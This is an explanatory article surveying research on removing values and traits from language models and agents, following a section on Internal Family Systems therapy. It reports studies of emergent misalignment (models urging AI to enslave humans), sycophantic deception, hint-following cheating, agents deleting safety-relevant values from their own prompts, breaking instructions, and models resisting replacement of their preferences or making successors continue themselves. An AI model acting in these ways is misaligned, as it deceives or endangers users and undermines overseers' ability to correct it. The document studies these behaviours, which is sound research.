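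Both methods can uncover a hidden function, but the critics' version makes it easier to conclude that there isn't one. A client told that every part has a good intention will probably keep looking until they find one. People can think of a plausible good intention for almost any habit, so finding one is weak evidence that it is real.

### Trials and reported harms

There are few trials of IFS, and most are small. The best-known randomized trial, from 2013, involved 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those who received IFS reported less pain and depression than those who received education about their illness, but the trial didn't test whether the therapy resolves conflicts between values.

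Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, gave IFS to ten adults with both PTSD and a substance use disorder. The study had no comparison group and mainly tested whether patients found the programme acceptable. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (2026), Ally and colleagues investigated how a similar programme might help 30 patients with PTSD, and called the evidence for its effectiveness preliminary.

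Even a large, successful trial wouldn't show that no part is bad. IFS also offers patients a sympathetic therapist and a chance to face painful memories, which might help them regardless of what they believe about parts. To test the claim, researchers could give two groups the same therapy and tell only one that every part has a good intention.

In 2025, *The Cut* reported on former patients of Castlewood, an eating disorder centre in Missouri that had used IFS. Some said their treatment had led them to believe memories of abuse that they later decided were false. Accounts from a single centre can't show how often IFS does harm. Suggestive therapists have also produced false memories with other methods, and nothing in IFS requires a therapist to suggest abuse. But a therapist who asks a frightened part what happened to it, and treats the answer as testimony, takes the risk Ngo identifies,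 that the patient may be inventing what the part says.

### Three claims about function

The slogan that no part is bad runs together three different claims:

- Every value once had a function.
- Every value has a function now.
- Every value deserves some weight in decisions.

The first is plausible for many habits that people learned under pressure, but probably false as a general rule. Beth's brainwashers gave her a devotion to philosophy for the dean's benefit, and it had never done anything for her. Some values may also be accidents of learning that never helped anyone.

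The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because circumstances change. Nor does the third follow from the second. Controlling her weight may really make a patient feel less helpless, but it can also kill her, and there are safer ways to gain control. The assistant's line about asking before deleting shows how the claims can come apart:

| The line's history | Did it once help the company? | Does it help now? | Does it deserve weight? |
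|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer wrote it after a loss, and there is still no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer wrote it, but reliable backups and an approval log now do its job | Yes | No | No |
| It still prevents losses, but a recovery folder would prevent the same ones without delay | Yes | Yes | Only until the folder is ready |
| A rival planted it, and it only causes delays | No | No | No |
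| A rival planted it, and it later turned out to protect the accounts | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who asks only where the line came from would get the second and last rows wrong, and someone who asks only whether it is useful would continue to accept the delays in the third. The assistant needs to find out what the line does now and whether something else could do it with less harm. A functional analysis of the kind used for self-injury could help with this.

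Listening can be worthwhile even if none of the three claims is true. The assistant can ask why the line exists even if it may turn out to be useless or malicious. But it should check any answer against the files, because an assistant that expects every line to have a good purpose could easily think of one for the rival's line.

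## Experiments on removing traits from language models

Nobody can look inside a patient to check that a value has gone, but researchers can put a trait into a language model, take it out again, and compare the result with a copy that never had it. They can also leave a trait alone and see what later training does to it, so they can measure both kinds of mistake.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights through a shorter round of training on chosen examples, and researchers use it to add or remove traits. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease.

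### How far a small change can spread

Editing one value in a model may also change its other traits. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but its behaviour also changed outside programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight test questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which here means harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, about 50 per cent of the newer GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned.

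Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code paired with user requests for flawed examples, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples seem to reveal. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that many harmful behaviours share internal features, so strengthening one behaviour strengthens the others.

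Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also produce some misaligned answers, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained models on peculiar tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

These experiments added something to a model, so they don't establish that removing something would affect its other behavior as widely. But a developer might well remove the assistant's reluctance by fine-tuning it on examples of deleting files without asking. If the assistant learned carelessness from those examples, it might become careless with passwords too.

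### Whether the trait comes back

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, on the same insecure code to make a model organism. It gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time. They repaired copies of it in several ways, then trained each copy on the code again to see how easily the misalignment returned.

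The simplest repair was ordinary fine-tuning on 500 questions with safe and helpful answers. It cut misalignment to 3.83 per cent, but training on 18,000 examples of bad code raised it again to 14.82 per cent.

Their own method, PEARL, is based on the observation that a repaired model rarely begins a bad answer and so isn't trained to abandon one. The researchers collect bad answers from the faulty model and cut them off at random points. The model under repair then continues each one several times. A second model scores the continuations, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model under repair is also trained on ordinary questions, which it answers from the beginning. After this training, misalignment was 1.02 per cent, and it stayed under 2 per cent however much bad code followed.

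| GPT-OSS-20B | Before the bad code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Repaired by ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Repaired with half-finished bad answers and a fixed correction | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Repaired by practice on whole answers only | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Repaired by PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

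The original model had no fault to recover, yet training on the bad code made it misaligned more than a quarter of the time. If ordinary fine-tuning had only hidden the fault, the repaired model should have relearned it faster than the original learned it, but it was slower. The fault also came back at only half its earlier strength, and only because researchers taught it again with thousands of examples. This is much weaker than the rebound people fear when they suppress a thought. However, the repair may have added some resistance to relearning, which could mask whatever remained of the fault.

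Training on half-finished bad answers helps little if the model only copies a set correction, so practice at recovering on its own seems to matter. Some of PEARL's advantage comes from the amount of practice, but it still did better when He and colleagues gave plain reinforcement learning the same 24 attempts per question. After 18,000 bad examples, misalignment was 1.50 per cent with plain reinforcement learning and 0.12 per cent with PEARL. PEARL was also well ahead under three other grading models, so the result doesn't depend on one grader.

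The effect of harmless training matters more in practice, because nobody would knowingly retrain a repaired model on bad code. To study it, He and colleagues also used a second model organism, which cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a note that a senior researcher at MIT had endorsed a wrong answer. Hints turned right answers into the hinted wrong ones 70.3 per cent of the time in the faulty model, 5.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.0 per cent after PEARL.

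They then trained the repaired models on 6,000 worked examples of reasoning unrelated to hints. Cheating rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent in the model repaired by ordinary fine-tuning, and from 2.0 to 4.1 per cent in the PEARL model. Broad misalignment did not return. After ordinary fine-tuning and the same harmless training, it fell from 3.62 to 0.88 per cent.

A possible reason is that, before anyone trained it to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1 per cent of the hints but was hardly ever misaligned. Harmless training may have moved the model back towards its earlier behaviour. That would fit *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which reports that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in their original training, and do so faster the further fine-tuning has moved them from it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found a rapid return when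 researchers reversed the training, however long the first round had lasted. If this is right, an agent could get rid of a recently planted value more easily than one it has had from the start.

On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the repair made by ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL's against 2,000 new examples of cheating. He and colleagues think this is because their repair examples dealt directly with the hints. A developer who knows exactly what triggers a fault may not need an elaborate method.

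### What else a removal takes away

Gradient ascent is a cruder way to remove a trait. It reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make particular answers less likely. On Qwen3-4B it cut the cheating rate to 0.6 per cent, the lowest of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 42.9 per cent for the original. Ranking the methods by cheating rate alone would therefore put the most destructive one first. With plain reinforcement learning, the same model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 53.8 to 25.1 per cent, and it still cheated 74.8 per cent of the time.

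Any accuracy test would reveal that kind of damage. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) found a kind that standard tests miss. They worked with two 32-billion-weight reasoning models that could answer a factual question correctly but would agree with a user's wrong answer if the system prompt told them to keep the user happy. Tang and Khanna count this as deception because the model asserts something it doesn't hold to be true.

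One way to remove the behaviour is to record how the model answers without the pressure, then train it to give the same answers under pressure. This removed almost all the deception. But none of the recorded answers mentioned the system prompt, so the model learned to behave as though it had no system prompt. It stopped following harmless instructions and stopped keeping secrets that the prompt required it to keep. Its written reasoning also stopped mentioning the pressure, even though a person monitoring the model would want to see that. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness.

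This is close to the wrongful pruning that would worry the company in the example. The deception was worth removing, but it relied on the same responsiveness to instructions that made the model useful. Training the assistant to disregard its line about asking could similarly teach it to disregard the next line, which lists the confidential folders.

Tang and Khanna's remedy, PACT, begins each training answer with a short acknowledgement of the pressure and a decision not to let it affect the answer. It also trains the model on harmless instructions so that it goes on following them. Deception fell from 50–67 per cent to 1.0–2.5 per cent, while instruction-following, secret-keeping and reasoning stayed at their original levels. In effect, the model learned to take in a demand without giving it any weight, whereas the first method had taught it to ignore what it was told.

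However, ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception. The same fine-tuning was much less effective on questions where the original model had resisted the pressure. Unlike He and colleagues' comparison, this suggests that part of the trait had survived, though the model may always have been harder to sway on those questions. Tang and Khanna could make a removal withstand this fine-tuning by simulating it during training, but the model then became worse at using its context. An agent that insists on removing a trait permanently may therefore lose more along with it.

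### Absent from behaviour, present inside

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a discarded behaviour remains in a model. They trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped writing sentences with the discarded rules, but when their input contained such a sentence, they still used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A model trained on two human languages and then fine-tuned on one showed the same pattern.

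The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate *η*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A steady push in one direction moves them about *η* × *t* in *t* steps, so the time needed to change behaviour is proportional to 1/*η*. Once the behaviour has changed, little steady push remains, and the weights drift at random. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as *η* × √*t*, and the time needed to erode what the model knows is proportional to 1/*η*². With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour takes ten times as long to stop and the knowledge behind it takes a hundred times as long to fade.

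A model can retain this knowledge without holding a hidden value. It has to know what a lie is to avoid telling one, and an assistant that no longer hesitates to delete files still needs to understand that some files cannot be recovered. The worry is that the knowledge makes the removed behaviour easy to restore.

Training a trait out of a model can also leave it in place in some situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked for the same answers in a template that looked like code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent.

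The gap was far larger when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent of questions with the coding template. They trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

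Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing material for a class. Models trained this way had seemed unharmed in the first experiments on emergent misalignment.

Preventing a trait from forming has a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues introduced inoculation prompting, in which developers add a sentence requesting the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to the training examples. The bad behavior in the examples then follows the request, so training changes the model's general behavior less. After training, the trait mostly doesn't appear when the sentence is absent. But Dubiński and colleagues could sometimes bring it out with a similar sentence, or even one that meant the opposite.

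An agent that has removed a value should therefore test itself in situations like those where it learned the value. If the assistant learned its reluctance from accounts of lost ledgers, a test with holiday photographs would provide little evidence about whether the reluctance was gone.

### The balloon effect

Developers sometimes leave a trait in place and block only the ways it shows. Kim and Choi (2026) tested the effects of this in *A balloon effect*. They told a model that it loved a particular animal, such as the raven, and asked it only to continue a list of numbers. The stated preference slightly changed which numbers the model wrote. Earlier research had found that a second model, called a student, can acquire the same preference by training on such lists, even though the lists never mention the animal.

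Kim and Choi looked for the character that most clearly revealed the trait, such as an 8 that appeared too often as the second digit. They banned it, had the model write new lists and looked again. They did this for all 192 combinations of 16 traits, six formats and two models. In 131 of these they found a character to ban, and in 102 of those they found another after the ban. Kim and Choi compare this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. No such chain appeared in 24 runs with neutral instructions.

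When they put the trait in by fine-tuning instead of an instruction, no new character appeared in any of 144 combinations. These models had no telltale character to ban, so this result doesn't mean the bans worked. In a harsher test, Kim and Choi banned every symbol the format needed, such as all digits in a list of numbers. The fine-tuned models then wrote the name of their trait in 136 of 192 combinations, and the instructed models did so in 104 of 192.

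Kim and Choi then banned the names as well. A model told to love snails wrote "Snail" when it couldn't use digits and "snai" when it couldn't use the full name. When the first three letters were banned, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

Much of the difference comes from the form in which a model holds a trait. The instruction gave the model a whole concept. A model told to love lions wrote more high numbers, and one told to love mice wrote more low ones, because the animal's size and speed influenced its choices. A concept like this affects many choices, so blocking one doesn't stop it from affecting the others. The fine-tuning mostly taught the model to favour the first fragment of a name, such as "ch" for the fish "chub". When Kim and Choi banned the name, the model wrote other words with the same fragment, such as "chum". When they banned the fragment too, they found no further trace of the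 trait.

That narrowness came from their training examples, which only stated a favourite animal. Fine-tuning can also change a model broadly, as emergent misalignment shows, so a developer can't assume that a fine-tuned trait will show up in only one kind of behaviour.

These bans suppressed the trait without removing it, because the sentence about loving ravens stayed in the prompt throughout. Deleting that sentence would have been the obvious way to remove the trait. If the company forbade the assistant to ask questions but left the line on its page, the reluctance might similarly show up as slow work or duplicate copies of every folder.

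Kim and Choi also tried to block the trait closer to its source. They traced it to 16 attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one place in a text to another. These were 1.4 per cent of the model's heads. While the model wrote, Kim and Choi replaced the heads' activity with activity from a model under neutral instructions. This stopped all four number chains they tried it on, and chains in two other formats. With digits banned, it also cut the share of list items in which a raven model wrote "raven" from 9.2 to 1.3 per cent.

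When Kim and Choi replaced 16 attention heads, what a student model learned fell by 46 per cent. It fell by 52 per cent when they also replaced heads that carried the animal's identity. Replacing the same number of random heads had no detectable effect. The true reduction from the 16 heads could be between 20 and 72 per cent, and they tested only one pair of animals in one model.

One of their bans, which covered 14 characters, reduced the student's learning even more, by about 74 per cent. But the difference between the lists that two differently instructed models wrote was still 81 per cent as large as before, so an overseer who judged by the lists alone would have thought the ban had hardly worked.

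### Traits that appear only later

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, found that a trait may not be safe to leave alone even if it never shows. They trained two models on documents about invented characters, each of whom had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither habit.

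Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of the first habit alone. The second habit also appeared, in 23 to 93 per cent of relevant answers across three characters and two models. For example, a model fine-tuned only to sound like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse. The second habit never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. More training in general did not explain it, because fine-tuning on a similar but different habit produced it at most 10 per cent of the time.

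Links learned from separate documents can also combine. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training in the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of relevant answers, although no document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. Someone could therefore read every training document and still not find the source of the whisky recommendations.

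When the researchers first trained the model against the hidden habit, the habit no longer appeared at all, and the model could still learn the rubber-duck style. Removing the habit did no obvious damage. But the researchers had to know which habit to remove, and they could not have learned this from the model's behaviour before the later training.

An agent that estimates *L*ₕ, the loss from honouring an unsound value, from the harm the value has done so far will therefore underestimate it. Suppose the assistant has a value that has never affected anything. It would set *L*ₕ at zero. If *L*ₚ, the loss from pruning a sound value, is 90, it would never remove the value. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company's next round of training will make the value affect the assistant's behaviour, and that it would then do 300 units of harm. *L*ₕ is then 30, and the threshold rises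 from 0 to 30/120, or 0.25. An assistant that gave the value a 20 per cent chance of being sound should now remove it.

Developers may be able to look for such links without further fine-tuning. Instructing a model to adopt the first habit brought out the second in 45 to 56 per cent of answers. A developer who plans to make the assistant faster could first instruct it to be fast and see what else changes. This helps only if the developer asks questions that would reveal the linked habit, and someone testing a science tutor is unlikely to ask about whisky.

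### From planted faults to an agent's values

In all these experiments, researchers chose the change and knew what they had planted, whereas an agent choosing its own edits would have to work out which of its traits was at fault. Also, nobody needed a model to follow false hints or to love ravens, so removing these traits could do harm only through side effects. The results therefore help estimate how much damage a removal does and whether the removal lasts, but not *q*, the probability that the value was worth keeping.

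Most of the models were small. Kim and Choi's had 3 to 4 billion weights, and Hahm and colleagues' had 9 billion and 20 billion. Larger models may behave worse. Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in more capable models, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier evidence that larger models return more strongly to their original behaviour.

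The researchers also kept the original weights, a safeguard people lack, so they could restore a model that gradient ascent had ruined. A saved copy would make removing a value much less dangerous for the assistant too, as long as someone else decides when to restore it, because the edited assistant may not want to go back.

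## Studies of AI agents that edit their own instructions

Much of what distinguishes one AI agent from another is stored in ordinary text files. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps an agent's values and constraints in one file and a log of its conversations in another. Anyone with access can read or change either file. No agent in the studies below could edit its own model weights, which are set by training. Likewise, the assistant in the example can delete its line about asking, but not any reluctance that came from training.

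### What models remove when left alone

Stroganov ran his experiment 54 times, three times for each combination of six models and three instructions. One instruction set no goal, another was for the model to make itself happier, and the third was for it to make itself better. In each round the model tried out a draft of its own system prompt in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopted the draft, rejected it, or declared itself finished. Nearly all runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

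The models stopped by themselves in 31 of the 54 runs. Whether they did so depended more on the model than on the instruction:

| Model | Runs in which it stopped by itself | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
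| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 2.8 |

The two Claude models did the most testing, rejected the most drafts and always stopped editing. Gemini also rejected many drafts but rarely stopped, so being critical of its own edits isn't enough to make a model stop. GPT-4o adopted almost every draft it wrote. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't finished.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. They probably came from training. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them edit anything. Each model's final prompts were slightly closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers.

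Other values were less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from a prompt that had included it. Stroganov detected this by searching for word stems such as "help" and "assist", so some of these losses may be changes of wording. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 371 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but when the model tested itself in more than 15 scenarios, it found no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version.

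Sonnet argued that values generate behaviour and that instructions about how to carry them out are overhead. Applying this principle would remove the assistant's instruction to ask before deleting, which is the only line that protects the accounts. A model that cares about truth and curiosity can't work out from those values that a particular drive has no backup.

Fifteen tests would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. If one folder in 1,000 is irreplaceable, as in the earlier example, and the assistant tests its shorter instructions on 15 random folders, it would miss the irreplaceable one more than 98 per cent of the time. Even if the line mattered for one folder in 20, the tests would include no such folder 46 per cent of the time.

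Stroganov also checked whether the models could judge if their edits had helped. He had five of them answer their own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model, using the old prompt, then compared the answers without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when he swapped the answers' order. For 20 of its edits, GPT-4o never had a stable preference. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer one's three times, although it had adopted all of these edits as improvements. In 631 notes on their edits and tests, none of the models considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

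These results support Stroganov's warning that stated values aren't the same as behaviour. GPT-4o kept the vocabulary of its core values through 100 rewrites that made no difference it could detect. *MicroVerse* (2026) lets 25 simulated agents revise their own profiles and tracks their stated moral boundaries. It likewise cautions that a new profile doesn't prove that an agent acts differently.

The experiment does not measure how often models wrongly remove a value or wrongly keep one. Every prompt started empty, so the models deleted only what they had written themselves, and nobody had decided in advance which values were worth keeping. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each condition had only three runs. A direct test would give an agent a page of instructions in which some lines prevent real losses and others serve a rival, then count how many of each it deletes.

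### Revising an assigned value

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, researchers chose the values that agents started with, taking them from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions. Agents that were given a value had a short statement of it in their instructions. Those assigned openness were to prefer bold changes, while those assigned conservation were to reuse proven approaches. Others were assigned self-enhancement or self-transcendence. The remaining agents received either an irrelevant text of similar length or no values.

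In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every session. In a follow-up, agents could edit the statement and carry their edits forward. The researchers ran this version ten times for each of the six starting texts, on a single programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon. These are the average scores for three of the six:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent could revise them |
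|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

With fixed values, the best and worst of the six groups scored about 60,400 points apart. When agents could revise their values, the gap was about 20,400, roughly a third as large. The researchers didn't measure whether the value statements themselves became more alike. In their preliminary reading, most of the statements became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length.

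The narrowing could have occurred because the original values lost influence as the agents added notes about the task. Both groups moved towards the score of agents with no values. Openness lost about 14,700 points and conservation gained about 25,300, while the average across all six groups hardly changed. This is a simpler explanation than reconciliation, in which bold agents learned when to be careful and careful agents learned when to be bold. Reconciliation should have improved the conservation agents without making the openness agents worse. Each agent also had only one of the two values, so it had no conflict between them to reconcile. Ngo's value concretization, in which a general value turns into a specific one, seems a better description.

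Judged by score, the openness agents partly pruned a value they should have kept, and the conservation agents partly pruned one they were better off without. The study therefore comes closer than Stroganov's to measuring wrongful pruning. But the score doesn't cover how easy the programs are to maintain, and in the runs with fixed values, AI reviewers rated the openness agents' programs as harder to maintain, on average, than the conservation agents'. The researchers also did not test whether the revised values would help on a different problem, where notes about polygons might be useless. The safety rules stayed locked throughout, so the agents could not delete a line like the assistant's.

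### Undoing an edit

Removing a value on trial is safer if restoring the deleted text also restores the agent's earlier behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether it does. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive agent that kept caveats to a minimum. The agent then had conversations in which users asked for speed, and it could store memories of them. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place.

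A second model scored the agent's answers to five risky workplace questions, such as whether to release a software fix after only brief testing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the decisive style scored 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent's behaviour also no longer fitted its own description. The score for how well the two matched fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

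The assistant faces almost the same choice between caution and speed, but the memories in this experiment make the result harder to interpret. One user had asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. A careful agent might reasonably keep giving that team quick answers. Tallam didn't test an agent that had gathered the same memories under the careful description, so the 0.68 combines any lasting effect of the edit with the effect of the users' requests.

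In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam used 50 stored items about unrelated technical questions instead. After the restoration, the difference in meaning between the agent's answers and the original agent's answers was still about 80 per cent of what it had been before. Tallam acknowledges that giving a model more to read could have this effect in general. That explanation seems likelier, because Tallam's team had written the items beforehand and they contained nothing from the time of the edit.

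*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that an agent's history can outweigh a change in its instructions. The researchers had models manage a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit. They then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, but left the record of earlier decisions in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and a version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers mostly did too. The simulation included messages in favour of profit during the second phase, so the record may not have been the only cause of the failures.

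In another of their tests, several models took over a fund after a change of goal. They invested new money according to the current goal but kept the shares the fund had bought under the old one. The assistant could make a similar mistake after a trial. With its line restored, it might ask about every new deletion but forget to cancel an automatic clean-up it had scheduled during the trial.

Incomplete recovery also affects abilities. In *CrystalMem* (2026), researchers cut an agent's memory to a quarter of its size and then restored the full allowance, but the agent's performance didn't fully return. Incomplete recovery can also be hard to notice. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that an agent's conversation could seem normal again when the agent had not returned to its assigned identity. A friendly chat with the assistant after the trial would therefore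 be poor evidence that its caution was back.

These findings weaken the case for trial removals. Suppose the value is as likely to be sound as not, and pruning a sound value would mean a loss of 100, as in the earlier example. The assistant removes the value's line for a week, keeps every folder recoverable, and learns for certain whether the value is sound. If it can fully restore a sound value, the expected loss is almost zero. If 68 per cent of the change remains after it restores the line, and does 68 per cent of the harm, the expected loss is 0.5 × 68 = 34, compared with 22 for keeping the value and running a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The trial is the better choice only if less than 44 per cent of the change would remain.

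The assistant can still make a trial reversible by restoring its memory as well as its instructions. Its weights haven't changed and it would receive the same text as before the trial, so any remaining difference in its answers would be random. But restoring the old memory would erase what the assistant had learned from the trial. It could avoid this by running the trial on a copy of itself and having the colleague record the results.

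Tallam and Menon's experiments are evidence about how hard it is to correct the mistake of pruning a sound value, which affects the size of *L*ₚ, the loss from that mistake. They don't measure how often agents make it. Wrongful honouring can also be hard to correct. If the assistant has followed a rival's line for a year, deleting the line may leave memories from that year that keep it asking needless questions.

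### Instructions that oppose trained values

A model's training can also work against its written instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested three coding models on three pairs of values: usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. In each run, an agent had 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value in a pair. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers ran each version ten times per model.

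GPT-5 mini followed an instruction to export user records without anonymising them when nothing in the code opposed it. When code comments argued for privacy, it broke the instruction almost every time. Under similar pressure, it also broke an instruction to skip a security check for speed, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely broke instructions that favoured privacy or security when the comments argued against them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry for two of the three pairs. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, knowingly broke the instruction to protect privacy.

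The programs were small, and the tasks forced a choice between two options. Some of the violations that occurred without pressure seem to have been errors, since a second model that looked for deliberate violations didn't confirm them. All three pairs involved privacy or security, so the results may not extend to other values.

The study doesn't directly measure either mistake, because the agents broke their instructions without editing them and the researchers didn't establish which instructions deserved to be followed. Some of the comments were made to look like notices from auditors or the legal department, and an agent that believed one could reasonably have put it ahead of an older instruction. Grok's disregard for privacy comes closest to wrongly removing a value, since Grok gave privacy no weight even though its instructions told it to protect it.

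Given this asymmetry, deleting the line may change the assistant's behaviour less than it expects if training has already made it cautious about data. A false warning in a folder, such as a notice that auditors have forbidden all deletions, could also exploit that caution, so a rival may not need to plant a new value.

### Values as part of the self

An agent may also protect a value because it considers the value part of itself. Frankfurt thought people regard their deepest concerns this way. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of five open models to give different answers to what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, a model learned that it was its weights, a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version described what the model was and when it would cease to exist.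 Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

They then described a maintainer who proposed to replace or end one of these five things, and asked the model whether it approved. Models that identified with their preferences rejected proposals to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often, on average, than the original models did. Models that identified with their goal rejected proposals to replace that goal 8 points more often. In 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal concerned something a model didn't identify with, it rejected the change less often than before, so the models didn't become more resistant to change in general.

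A description of what the model was therefore had an effect like the one goal preservation theory predicts. The models learned that they were their preferences "whatever they are", so the description applied to any preferences. A model that believes this has a reason to refuse the removal of a planted value as well as a sound one. It would be better protected against wrongful pruning but more prone to wrongful honouring. Hao and Ho didn't measure either, because they never specified whether the preferences were good.

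Such a model might also pass its values on. In another scenario, the model configured a more capable replacement. The original models almost always had the successor follow the operator, and made it a continuation of themselves in 4 per cent of their answers, compared with 43 per cent for models that identified with their preferences. An unsound value could become entrenched this way even if the operator retired the agent that first held it.

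All of these answers were choices between options in imagined situations, and no model could act on them. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, and they changed the weights themselves instead of letting the models edit their own instructions. If written instructions have a similar effect, the wording of the assistant's page could matter. Once there is a backup, an assistant told "you are an assistant who always asks" might be less willing to let the company drop the rule than one given only the rule "Ask before deleting."
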